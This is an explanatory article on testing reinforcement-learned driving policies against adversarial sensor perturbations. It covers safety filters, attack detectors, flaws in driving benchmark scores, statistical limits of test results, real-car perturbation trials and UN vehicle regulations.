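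Even random errors in its inputs can make a safety filter less effective. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) added noise to the distances that five filters received on a simulated robot. For one filter, the noise sharply increased collisions and left the robot's arm further from its goal. Two others stayed fairly stable. These results are preliminary.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, designed a filter to protect against false readings. It calculates every state that could have produced the current camera image, given the limit on the attack, and approves an action only if it is safe in all of them. They tested it on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, whose network estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. An attack steered the aircraft off the runway when the filter was off, but the aircraft stayed on the runway when it was on.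 Each step took about 0.03 seconds to calculate, within the 0.1 seconds available.

The proof requires the attack to be small enough that one direction of steering is safe for all the states in question. The guarantee fails if some of them require steering left and others require steering right. The computation needed to find V also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 grid points per variable, the aircraft's three variables give 125,000 combinations, while the left turn's 26 inputs would give about 10⁴⁴. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which deals with driving, uses reinforcement learning to approximate the safe set instead. Such an approximation can handle more variables, but an error in it could make an unsafe state look safe.

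GUARDIAN's guarantee also covers only staying on the runway, not reaching the end of it. If a car used a similar filter and its gap measurements could be wrong by 10 m, it would have to treat any reported gap under 10 m as possibly zero. It could never pull up close behind another car in a queue, even if nobody was attacking it.

### Choosing the best action for the worst possible state

An agent can use the same kind of reasoning to choose its actions in the first place. For each action, it considers every true state that could lie behind the reading, takes the lowest Q-value, and then picks the action whose lowest value is highest:

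π(o′) = argmax over a of min over s in B(o′) of Q(s, a)

In the left turn from earlier, the agent turns only if an oncoming car at 10 m/s is at least 37 m away. If the reading is 40 m and could be wrong by 5 m, the true gap could be only 35 m, so the agent waits.

Earlier readings can narrow the range of possible distances. If the reading one second ago was 55 m, the car was then between 50 and 60 m away. At a steady 10 m/s it must now be between 40 and 50 m away, and the new reading rules out anything above 45 m. Every remaining possibility is safe, so the agent can turn. But if the other driver might have accelerated at 2.5 m/s² during that second, the gap could be 38.75 m and the speed 12.5 m/s. That leaves only 3.1 seconds, so the agent has to wait.

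Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested whether the protection comes from using this rule at test time or from training with it. They trained agents in different ways and ran each with and without the rule on two grid worlds and CartPole, none of which involves driving. Most of the protection came from using the rule at test time. Agents that had trained under attack but then took the action with the highest Q-value did about as well under attack as agents with standard training, so the extra calculation at every step is hard to avoid. On one grid world, the rule also made the agent overly cautious when there was no attack, because the agent could rarely narrow the possible states down to one.

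### Detecting an attack, and then what?

A detector looks for signs that something is wrong with the input. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built one for a PPO agent that received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles in a highway simulator. The detector monitors the activity inside the policy network and raises an alarm if it differs too much from the activity during normal driving. It learned only from normal driving, so it didn't need examples of attacks.

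The researchers tried 11 detection methods against attacks that forced the agent to brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. Most of the methods separated attacked from normal steps almost perfectly. But these results are for the largest perturbation in the study, equivalent to moving nine inputs from one end of their range to the other. The attacks also were not designed to evade the detector, unlike the illusory attacks described earlier.

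The detector prevented crashes in the closed-loop test, but the simulated car never had to make a safe stop. The researchers ended the run when the alarm went off and treated it as a stop in the emergency lane, which makes false alarms look harmless. They had set the detector to raise a false alarm in 10% of checks on normal driving, and a run could last 40 steps. If each check were independent, about 98.5% of full-length normal runs would contain a false alarm, and reducing that to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.025% per check. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the true share of runs with a false alarm is probably lower than 98.5%, but the study doesn't report it.

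A detector that ends nearly every run early will prevent crashes simply because the car drives less. To find out whether it really helps, researchers would have to simulate what happens after the alarm and count the runs in which the car never reaches its destination.

A real car needs a plan for when the alarm goes off. It can reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, but it has to find a free space and check for traffic, possibly with the same readings that set off the alarm. To avoid relying on those readings, it would need a second sensor that the adversary can't reach, or a short memory of the scene from before the attack. Stopping in the lane requires less information but can be dangerous, especially in the middle of a left turn. Some adversaries also want the car to stop. One of the attacks in the study by Pintor and colleagues aimed to make the car stop on the highway, and an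 adversary with that goal would only have to set off an alarm if the car stopped at every one.

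## What should a robustness test measure?

A collision rate doesn't show how many trips a car abandoned. An average return, a composite driving score or a percentage improvement can also make an agent look robust when it crashes or stalls.

### Why the return misleads

Under the left-turn reward, a car that drives fast for ten steps and then crashes earns more than one that never moves, so a test that ranked policies by return would rank the crashing policy higher.

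Even averaged over many runs, return can be higher for a policy that sometimes crashes than for one that never does. Suppose a cautious policy drives at 11 m/s and never crashes, while a faster one drives at 13 m/s but crashes after ten steps in one run out of five, earning about 7.7 points in each crashed run. If all other runs last 30 steps, the cautious policy averages 22.0 points without discounting and the faster one 22.3. The faster policy would stay ahead until it crashed in about 22% of its runs. These speeds are close to those of CARRL and PPO without an attack, so comparing them by return could easily favour the wrong policy.

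### One number for crashes and unfinished routes

The CARLA Leaderboard, the public competition for driving agents, instead uses a composite score, which multiplies the percentage of the route the car completes by a penalty factor for infractions. In the older version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with another vehicle multiplied the factor by 0.60. A car that completed its route but hit one vehicle scored 60, the same as a car that drove perfectly for 60% of the route and then stopped.

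The current formula, from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, adds up the infractions before it applies the penalty:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is their weight, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. This is what a completed route scores under each version:

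| Infractions on the route | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One red light | 70 | 71.4 |
| One collision with a vehicle | 60 | 58.8 |
| One collision with a pedestrian | 50 | 50 |
| Two collisions with vehicles | 36 | 41.7 |
| Five collisions with vehicles | 7.8 | 22.2 |

The car that stops at 60% of the route now scores slightly higher than the one that hits a vehicle and finishes, but you still can't tell from average scores which agent crashes. If one agent hits a vehicle in a tenth of its runs and another stalls at 60% of the route in a tenth of its runs, their averages are 95.9 and 96.0.

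The developers changed the formula because the old one rewarded early stopping. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where a car should stop. If it drives a fraction x of an L-kilometre route, and its infractions multiply the penalty factor by I per kilometre, the expected score is roughly

100 × x × I^(Lx)

This is highest at x = −1 / (L ln I). Their agent, trained by imitation, had an I of about 0.43 on routes of about 10.3 km, so its best stopping point was after 11.5% of the route, or 1.2 km. In practice they made it stop after 1.5 km. Its average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though it drove no better and covered only 11% of its routes instead of 69%.

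CARLA confirmed in 2025 that entrants had been using this trick, and advised against comparing scores from the two versions. Under the new formula, stopping no longer raises the expected score of a car that makes mistakes at a steady rate, but it can still do so just before a dangerous junction. A car that has covered 90% of its route without an infraction has 90 points, and would score higher on average by stopping if continuing carried more than a 24% risk of hitting a vehicle. At the halfway point, it would score higher by continuing even if a collision were certain, because finishing the route with one collision earns 58.8 points, compared with 50 for stopping.

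Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, reports a success rate next to the driving score. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car succeeds only if it reaches its destination in time without breaking any traffic rule, and the benchmark reports speed relative to nearby traffic separately. The two main measures can differ widely. Zimmerlin and colleagues' agent had a driving score of 84 but succeeded on only 67% of routes. The overall success rate also hides differences between skills, as the agent succeeded on 83% of routes that tested emergency braking but 40% of those that tested giving way. However, as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out, the success rate ignores how severe a failure is, so running a red light counts the same as hitting a pedestrian.

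### A parked car can score 58

NAVSIM, another widely used benchmark, rates the path that a driving model plans in a recorded street scene. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for its original score:

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

*MORE* (2026) explains the five parts of the driving score. NC penalises collisions that are the car's fault, DAC checks that the car stays on the drivable area, and TTC checks that no collision is imminent. C measures comfort, and EP compares the car's progress with what a reference planner could safely achieve.

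Suppose a car does not move when the light is green and the road ahead is clear. It hits nothing, stays on the road and gives its passengers a smooth ride. Only EP is 0, so the car scores 7/12, or 58 points out of 100. Version 2 of the benchmark adds other criteria, and the same behaviour would score 11/16, or 69 points. That version multiplies the scores of two stages, so a car that stayed still in both would get 47. An attack that stopped the car from moving would therefore look much milder than one that caused a collision with another vehicle, which brings the score to 0.

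In the first version of NAVSIM, the model plans once and the simulator follows that plan for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats it as an open-loop test. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that this version's score tracked closed-loop results better than an older open-loop score did, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a strong correlation between version 2's score and closed-loop results. But both papers compared NAVSIM's score with another composite score, in traffic without an adversary.

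Requiring a minimum amount of progress can catch a car that stays parked. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a closed-loop score that drops to 0 if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance an expert would, but a car that stops after a quarter of that distance still meets the minimum.

In their closed-loop test with adversarial traffic, Geng and colleagues multiplied the NAVSIM score by the share of the route covered. UniAD's result fell from 0.68 to 0.36, which could mean that it crashed more or that it froze. Only the score's separate components show that it crashed more. The other model, VAD, got a perfect comfort score in adversarial traffic but failed to complete 59% of the scenes.

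### A ratio can reward a bad driver

Another approach is to compare each agent with its own normal performance. Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024), in *S-RAF*, did this in CARLA with blocked cameras, faulty sensors, bad weather and unusual traffic. There was no adversary. They ran a route several times for each kind of disturbance j and kept the lowest driving score, Dⱼ. From this they calculated a robustness ratio:

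sⱼ = Dⱼ / D

D is the agent's score without a disturbance. The final ranking uses the average of the lowest scores Dⱼ over all kinds of disturbance. The table shows the results for three agents from CARLA competitions, including results with noise added to the camera images.

| Agent | Normal score | Ratio with camera noise | Score with camera noise | Average of the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
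| LBC | 12.5 | 0.472 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| NEAT | 19.5 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 12.3 |
| InterFuser | 54.4 | 0.239 | 13.0 | 34.5 |

A weak agent has little performance to lose, so its ratio can be high even if it always drives badly. LBC has the best ratio, but InterFuser with a noisy camera still scores slightly higher than LBC with a perfect one. LBC's ratio was 0.999 for three other disturbances, although it completed only 28% of its routes on average. Omeiza and colleagues warn that LBC doesn't seem safe despite its ratios.

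The average in the last column can also hide a near-total failure. NEAT scored almost zero under camera noise but still had a higher average than LBC. The lowest score depends on the number of runs. If an agent fails 5% of its runs by chance, 40% of ten-run tests will include at least one failure, compared with 14% of three-run tests.

### Reporting each outcome separately

A clearer report assigns every run to exactly one outcome:

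| Outcome | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Collision | Every run with a collision, even if the car arrives later |
| Non-arrival | Runs in which the car neither collides nor arrives in time |
| Arrival with a violation | Arrivals without a collision in which the car ran a red light, left the road or broke another rule |
| Arrival without a violation | All other runs |

The four shares add up to 100%. Collisions have to be counted first because a car can crash and still arrive. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a run in which their agent turned left into an oncoming vehicle, recovered, and completed its route. A test that measured only arrivals would count this run as a success.

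The left-turn studies report success and collision rates, and the remaining runs are non-arrivals, in which the car neither crashed nor arrived. In Fan and colleagues' results for TD3, non-arrivals rose from 3% without an attack to 9% and 51% at bounds of 0.01 and 0.03, then fell to 18% at 0.05. The collision rate rose to 77% at that largest bound, so the fall in non-arrivals doesn't mean that TD3 coped better. The adversary earned no reward for stopping the car, so it may have turned stalls into crashes.

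A robustness test should report delay separately, because average speed is a poor substitute. PPO averaged 13.05 m/s without an attack and 13.67 m/s under an attack with a bound of 0.05, even though it crashed in 99% of the attacked runs. A better measure is how much longer a trip takes under attack than in the same traffic without one. Researchers can calculate this only for runs that arrive, so they have to report the arrival rate too. Otherwise, an agent could improve its average delay by failing in all the difficult runs.

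Comfort also needs a direct measure, such as the number of hard brakes per kilometre. Fan and colleagues tested how random noise changes the agent's chosen acceleration. The change never exceeded 0.15 for IGCARL but sometimes exceeded 0.2 for DARRL. If accelerations are scaled from −1 to 1, these values correspond to about 1.1 and 1.5 m/s². They suggest how rough the ride might feel, but they don't measure whether the car would reach its destination.

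A test should report all these figures separately for each kind of perturbation, alongside the results without any perturbation. Ideally, it should also pair each false observation with a real hazard that looks similar, so that a policy can't do well on both by ignoring every change or by stopping at every change.

### How to read a reported improvement

Even when a paper reports separate rates, its headline figure can be misleading. For example, IGCARL's 27.9% improvement over DARRL is a relative figure, and the absolute difference is 19 percentage points. The share of failed runs fell from 31.83% to 12.83%, so the same result could also be described as a 60% reduction in failures.

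Wei and colleagues, by contrast, use the percent sign for differences in percentage points. Their abstract reports a reduction in collisions of at least 22.66%, which is the difference between SAC-Lag's collision rate of 61.33% and CARRL's 38.67% at a bound of 0.07. The relative reduction is 37%. Elsewhere they describe CARRL's collision rate of 3.67% as a 46.1% reduction, but that rate was measured at a bound of 0.03 and the 46.1-point difference at 0.05.

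IGCARL's success rate was also higher at a bound of 0.05 than at 0.03, although a fixed policy's true worst-case success rate can't rise as the bound grows. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the gap would be more than three times its standard error even if each figure came from only 200 runs.

If the researchers trained a separate policy for each bound, the table doesn't show how either policy would perform at the other bound, and a car couldn't choose between them because it wouldn't know the attacker's bound. If they used one policy for both bounds, the attack at 0.05 was too weak, and the true worst-case success rate there is at most about 74.5%. The same correction would lower DARRL's rate to 57.25%, so IGCARL's lead would shrink from 19 points to 17.

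The attacks in both left-turn studies may be weak because they calculate each false reading in 50 steps of size ε/50. These steps add up to exactly ε, so an input value that moves in the wrong direction even once can no longer reach the limit in the right direction. An attack with larger steps and several random starting points might find more harmful readings.

The strength of the baseline also matters. Without an attack, DARRL succeeded in 98.5% of runs in Fan and colleagues' paper but 81.67% in Wei and colleagues' paper. SAC's success rate was also lower in the second paper (89.17%, compared with 100%), while TD3's was higher (87.33%, compared with 74.4%). Both papers come from largely the same group and use the same manoeuvre, simulator and default traffic density, but their training setups differ, for example in batch size, so the baselines are different policies with the same names.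 When a baseline fails in 18% of runs without an attack, part of the new method's lead under attack may be unrelated to robustness.

Such reproduction problems also occur outside adversarial training. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) found that the released version of InterFuser reached less than half its reported score on the first CARLA Leaderboard. The same leaderboard silently gave 0 points for any route on which an agent's software crashed, so a low score didn't always reflect bad driving. Researchers can reduce such doubts by releasing their trained policies and tuning the baselines as thoroughly as their own method.

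### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs against a particular defence after training has finished. It shows whether the defence still works against an attacker who has studied it.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, trained new adversaries against finished policies that controlled simulated robots, not cars. Their adversary can perturb the robot's observations but has no access to its network or training reward. It learns only whether the robot completes its task, for instance by running far enough. Early in training it hardly ever makes the robot fail, so it gets little guidance. The researchers therefore added a bonus for exploration:

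adversary's objective = damage to the robot's task + τ × exploration

The weight τ controls how much the exploration bonus counts. The bonus has four versions, which reward the adversary for leading the robot into as many different states as possible, reaching states that its earlier attempts rarely reached, steering the robot towards harmful states, or behaving differently from its own past policies.

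Zheng and colleagues' new attacks cut the performance of agents trained with WocaR, then a leading defence, by 34% to 54% across four tasks. One of these agents, a two-legged walker, had learned to lower its body for stability. An earlier learned attack could neither slow it down nor make it fall, but the new one made it lean forward until it fell. The researchers also found that a defence could withstand one version of their attack and fail against another.

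This is why a test should also include attack types that the developers held back from training. A policy trained against false distances could be tested against false speeds, visual patches or a driver who cuts in. Held-out attacks show whether the protection extends to new attacks, but they don't replace adaptive ones, because an unfamiliar attack can still be weak. In one CARRL test, the agent was attacked at every step, a schedule held out from training. A tougher test would train a new adversary against the finished policy and reward the adversary for every run in which the car doesn't arrive safely.

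Testers also have to decide how to combine the results of several attacks. Suppose three attacks each cause failures in a different 10% of starting situations. The success rate is 90% under each attack, but an adversary who can recognise the situation and choose the right attack reduces it to 70%. To measure this fairly, testers should choose the attack for each situation first and then count the results in new runs. If they keep the worst run out of many, they will also count bad luck as vulnerability.

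### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Hostile traffic can cause collisions that no driving policy could have avoided. If 15% of the scenarios in a test are impossible, an agent that succeeds in 80% of all scenarios has handled 94% of the solvable ones, and an agent that succeeds in 60% has handled 71%. Readers who don't know the share of solvable scenarios can't tell how far either agent is from the best possible result.

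Testers can estimate the share of unsolvable scenarios by letting several good reference drivers attempt each one. A scenario that none of them completes may still be solvable, so the report should give the results for all scenarios as well as for those known to be solvable. Every agent should also face the same set, because an adversary that adapts to each agent may give some of them more unsolvable scenarios than others.

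The reference drivers should start at the beginning of the scenario, not just before the impact. Otherwise, if an agent approaches a junction much too fast and crashes, the crash could be counted as unavoidable. For a similar reason, testers should report total collisions alongside the number that were the car's fault.

### What 200 runs can and can't show

Fan and colleagues calculated their rates over 200 runs, and several policies had no collisions when they weren't attacked. At 95% confidence, the true collision rate of these policies could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no collisions in 200 runs is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. At that rate, a taxi making ten such turns a day would crash about once a week.

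As a rule of thumb, n runs without a collision support an upper limit of 3/n:

| Runs without a collision | Highest collision rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

More runs with the same policy don't show how much the result depends on training. The random seed of a training run determines the network's initial weights and the random events it learns from, and two seeds can produce very different policies. In Wei and colleagues' study, the results for DARRL's trained copies had a spread of 24 points at a bound of 0.05. With 200 runs for each copy, the spread would be only about 3.5 points if the copies were equally good, so most of the variation must come from training. A developer who used one copy could get an unusually good or bad one. The test report should list the result for every copy, including the worst.

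A very small spread can be suspicious too. CARRL's success rate at a bound of 0.07 was 61.33%, with a spread of 0.29 points across copies. Even equally good copies should differ by about 3.4 points with 200 independent runs each, or 2.2 points with 500. The copies may all have driven through the same traffic, which would make them easier to compare, but then the spread doesn't show how the results would change in different traffic.

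The number of runs behind this result is also unclear. Wei and colleagues report training five copies and testing each in 500 runs. The average success rate over these 2,500 runs would have to be a multiple of 0.04%, but 61.33% and most of the other success rates in that table are not. The 61.33% figure does match 368 successes in 600 runs, which would be three copies with 200 runs each. The researchers may have left out some runs, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

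A small improvement in score can be due to chance. On the CARLA Leaderboard, Zimmerlin and colleagues' agent rose from 5.2 to 5.6 after they filtered its training data, but they also found that identical agents could differ by more than one point between submissions. They recommend testing several seeds before drawing strong conclusions.

### The case for a single score

A table with many columns is harder to use than one number. A city choosing between two robotaxi companies needs a way to rank them, and so does a developer picking one of fifty trained policies. Separate figures also let each company advertise its best result. Omeiza and colleagues argue that companies often develop their own metrics, which makes it hard for regulators to compare their vehicles fairly. A single score with a public formula at least sets the weight of each measure before anyone knows the results.

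Regulators can get most of these benefits by requiring everyone to publish the same measures for the same tests, without combining them into one score. A single score also hides a judgement about how bad each failure is. In CARLA's formula, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score as much as leaving half the route undriven. That weighting may be acceptable in a research competition, but few people would want to choose a taxi service by it.

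If the city needs a ranking, it could first set a maximum collision rate for every kind of perturbation and exclude any agent that exceeds it. It could then rank the remaining agents by their lowest arrival rate under any of the attacks, and use delay to break ties. A parked car would pass the collision limit but come last in the ranking. An agent that exceeded the limit under one kind of attack couldn't make up for it with good results elsewhere. The city would still have to choose the limit and run enough tests to check that agents meet it. With a limit of 0.1%, an agent would have to complete about 3,000 runs without a collision for each kind of perturbation.

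## Do results from simulation hold on real roads?

The most direct test of whether simulation results hold on real roads would be to attack the same reinforcement-learned policy in the same way in a simulator and in a full-size car, then compare how often the car crashes or fails to reach its destination. None of the studies described here did this. The nearest evidence comes from a real car that ran other kinds of driving software and from a toy robot that ran a reinforcement-learned policy.

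### A real car on a short street

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself along a public street. The street is 450 m long and has three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the right-hand lane. It has no intersections or pedestrian crossings, so the test included no maneuvers like an unprotected left turn. The car drove at a fixed speed of 20 km/h.

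The researchers tested two driving systems, neither trained by reinforcement learning. One is a neural network that steers from camera images and learned by imitating 150 recorded drives. The other, Autoware Mini, uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The system groups laser points that are close together into obstacles and plans a path around them.

The 72 perturbations imitate problems such as snow, glare, blur, sensor noise and missing data. Of these, 41 affect the camera, at five severities each, and 31 affect the LiDAR, at three severities each. The researchers didn't optimise any of them to make the car fail.

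The researchers first ran an open-loop test, in which they applied every perturbation to a 128-second recording and compared the outputs with those for the unaltered recording. Next, they replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to find out which perturbations the hardware could calculate fast enough for live use. Finally, they altered the live sensor data during closed-loop driving.

The limit for live use was 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 per LiDAR scan. Five camera perturbations were too slow on average, and 11 LiDAR perturbations exceeded the limit at least some of the time. One detailed model of falling snow took about 36 seconds per scan. The researchers therefore added simpler versions of snow, rain and fog, in which a laser point at distance d survives with probability

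P(d) = e^(−αd)

A larger α means worse weather. If α is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points from an object 10 m away remain, but only 37% of those from an object 50 m away. The simple versions of rain and fog hid more obstacles than the detailed ones, so they are harsher tests, though not necessarily more realistic.

### What the recording missed

The table shows five of the camera perturbations. The middle column gives the typical change in steering-wheel angle that each one caused on the recording, at the severity that changed the angle most.

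| Perturbation | Steering error on the recording | Live drive at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 138° | Steering too erratic to start the run |
| Raindrops | 79° | Completed the route |
| Histogram equalisation (a contrast adjustment) | 65° | Completed the route with jerky steering |
| Pixelation | 36° | Oversteered after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges and fine detail) | 18° | Collided after 96% of the route |

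Of the 36 camera perturbations fast enough for live driving, 15 made the car fail at one or more severities. The four with the largest average steering errors in the recording were also the most disruptive on the road, and all caused failures at three or more severities. But a developer who used the recording to choose which perturbations to test on the road would probably have left out the high-pass filter.

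Lambertenghi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between steering error on the recording and failure on the street, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. They also report that none of the five worst camera settings on the recording were among the five worst on the street. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because most settings seem to have had only one live run. More than 30 of them would then have tied for the highest failure rate, and any choice of five would be arbitrary.

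For the LiDAR system, lost detections on the recording were a poorer guide to failures in the live test, with a correlation of 0.40. Of the 20 LiDAR perturbations tested live, 16 caused at least one failure, usually a collision, and six caused failures at all three severities. Impulse noise was one of those six, although on the recording the system still found 96% of the obstacles it had found without noise. When laser points were randomly removed instead, the system found only 74% of those obstacles, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity.

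Timing may explain this. During the live runs, the system sometimes stopped detecting parked cars for a few scans. The recording has five scans per second, and at 20 km/h a car travels 1.1 m between scans. If the system misses an obstacle for three scans, the car travels more than 3 m before it can react. These brief gaps hardly change an average over the whole recording.

These results are strong evidence against relying on open-loop tests, but weaker evidence against relying on simulators. The study compared a recording with live driving and did not simulate the street. A closed-loop simulator might have predicted many of the same failures, because it would also have let steering errors build up and parked cars vanish at bad moments.

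One result suggests a gap between artificial and real disturbances. The camera system completed its route with computer-generated raindrops at the highest severity, but failed in all three runs with real raindrops. The runs with real raindrops covered a longer part of the street, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Training with artificial bad weather

The runs with real raindrops were part of a second experiment, in which the researchers trained the camera network further on the original training images plus one perturbed copy of each, choosing the perturbation and its severity at random. They then drove the full street with the old and new versions of the network, three times in each condition.

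| Condition | Runs completed, original network | Runs completed, retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the retrained network also drove slightly more accurately in ordinary conditions. Crude artificial disturbances can therefore help a car cope with real ones. But 12 successes in 12 difficult runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also didn't train a third version on unaltered images for the same length of time, so part of the improvement could come from the extra training.

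The Passat's network trained on broad changes to its images, but this wasn't adversarial training because nobody searched for the images that would mislead it most. Korkmaz found that training against worst-case noise gave little protection against broad changes such as brightness. Nobody has tested the Passat's network against worst-case noise.

Both experiments used one car on one street, and the camera network had trained on that street, though in another season. The live test also began at the highest severity and moved to lower ones only after a failure, so it could miss perturbations that do the most harm at medium severity, as artificial lightning did on the recording.

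The fixed speed is the most important limitation for a reader interested in needless stops, because the camera network only steered and couldn't have braked for a false obstacle. The researchers sorted failures into erratic starts, too little steering, too much steering, leaving the road and collisions. None of these categories describes a car that stops and stays there.

### Attacks on the cameras in simulated traffic

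*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate attacks, but only in CARLA. The attacks targeted Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine camera and LiDAR data and learned to drive by imitation. The adversary could alter only the camera images and had no access to either agent, even to test inputs.

Two of the attacks imitate interference with the camera hardware. In the first, sound waves disturb the image stabiliser's motion sensors and blur the picture. In the second, electromagnetic signals put coloured strips across the picture. The third attack adds faint patterns that make object detectors detect objects that aren't there.

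The agents drove a 1,130 m route in dense traffic, at 20 steps per second. Each attack altered the images at every step, every fourth or every eleventh. The table gives the driving score, calculated with CARLA's older formula, and the share of the route completed.

| Attack | Transfuser: score | Transfuser: route | Interfuser: score | Interfuser: route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 74 | 74% |
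| Blur, every step | 0.1 | 65% | 1.5 | 9% |
| Blur, every 4th step | 18 | 100% | 26 | 75% |
| Blur, every 11th step | 36 | 100% | 70 | 100% |
| Strong interference, every step | 0.3 | 0.3% | 60 | 100% |
| Strong interference, every 4th step | 100 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Strong interference, every 11th step | 22 | 100% | 100 | 100% |

Blurring the image about twice a second cut Transfuser's score to 36. The blurring followed a fixed schedule, so an adversary that learned when to attack, like the one in the left-turn studies, might need fewer altered images.

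Under constant strong interference, Transfuser covered about 3 m of the route and committed no infractions, so a test that counted only collisions would have given it a perfect score. Interfuser did better under that attack, which Sahu and colleagues credit to its built-in safety controller, which limits the actions the car may take. But the controller also made Interfuser drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, so it ran out of time even without an attack.

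Interfuser's score rose from 74 to 100 when strong interference was applied at every eleventh step. The coloured strips probably didn't make the car drive better. The paper gives one result per setting, on a single route, and small differences in traffic can determine whether a car gets stuck or runs a red light. The collapse under constant blur is too large to dismiss and occurred in both agents, but the smaller differences between schedules may be mostly chance.

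The same paper presents a detector that compares the left, centre and right camera images with each other and with those from the previous step. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which came from a different route than the training samples, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. However, its training data included examples of the same three attacks. When the researchers tried to detect attacks as unusual images, without such examples, the blur stood out but the other two attacks looked much like normal driving.

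The detector produced no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17% per check. At 20 checks per second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. The detector's output also never affected how the car drove. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a switch to a backup controller that parks the car, but they leave this, and attackers who know about the detector, to later work.

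### A printed patch and a toy robot

Pan and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real robot, which they describe as the first attack on a physical robot trained by reinforcement learning. The robot was an Anki Vector, a small toy with a camera, in a closed playground. Its policy could go forward, turn left or turn right, and was trained with a reward of 3 points for moving forward and −10 for hitting something.

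A printer can't reproduce every colour, and nobody can mount a patch at exactly the planned position and angle. The researchers therefore optimised the patch over many random crops, rotations and changes in brightness and contrast. They then put the patch in five positions and turned the robot to 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side.

| Position of the patch | Success rate with access to the network | Success rate with queries only |
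|---|---|---|
| In front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

An attacker who could only query the policy did almost as well as one who knew its weights. A small error in the position of the patch made a bigger difference than not knowing the weights. Attacks that change the input data directly don't depend on placing a patch accurately, so their success rates in a simulator probably overstate how well a poster would work on a real street.

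The success rates seem to count single wrong decisions from fixed viewpoints rather than collisions during a drive. A robot that chooses wrongly from one angle may correct itself a moment later or drive into a wall. The experiment shows that a pattern can change what a reinforcement-learned policy does even when it is printed, placed in a room and seen through a camera, but the results can't be used to estimate how often a full-size car would crash.

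### Do safety rules require tests under attack?

Two UN regulations divide the subject between them. One covers cyberattacks on vehicles and the other covers automated driving.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks before a vehicle type can be approved. It lists threats they must consider, including false satellite-positioning messages, messages reporting vehicles that don't exist, malicious commands on the car's internal network, and interference with sensors. It also suggests comparing data from different sources to defend against manipulated sensor data.

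This regulation would clearly cover an adversary who broke into the car and altered the left-turn agent's 26 inputs. It is less clear whether it covers a poster or a driver who cuts in, because both leave the car's electronics intact. Manufacturers have to consider the listed risks and any other relevant ones, so they could include a poster. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer could argue that a poster is outside its scope.

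The regulation covers attacks that stop a car as well as those that make it dangerous, since its list of possible effects includes "vehicle functions stop working". However, it sets no minimum success rate under attack. Manufacturers must test their defences, and the approval authority checks a sample, mainly for the risks the manufacturer rated as high. A test could confirm that the car rejects forged messages without anyone driving it under attack.

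The second regulation, draft UN Regulation 185, was not yet law in early December 2026. A UN forum approved the rules for fully automated driving in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and countries had six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

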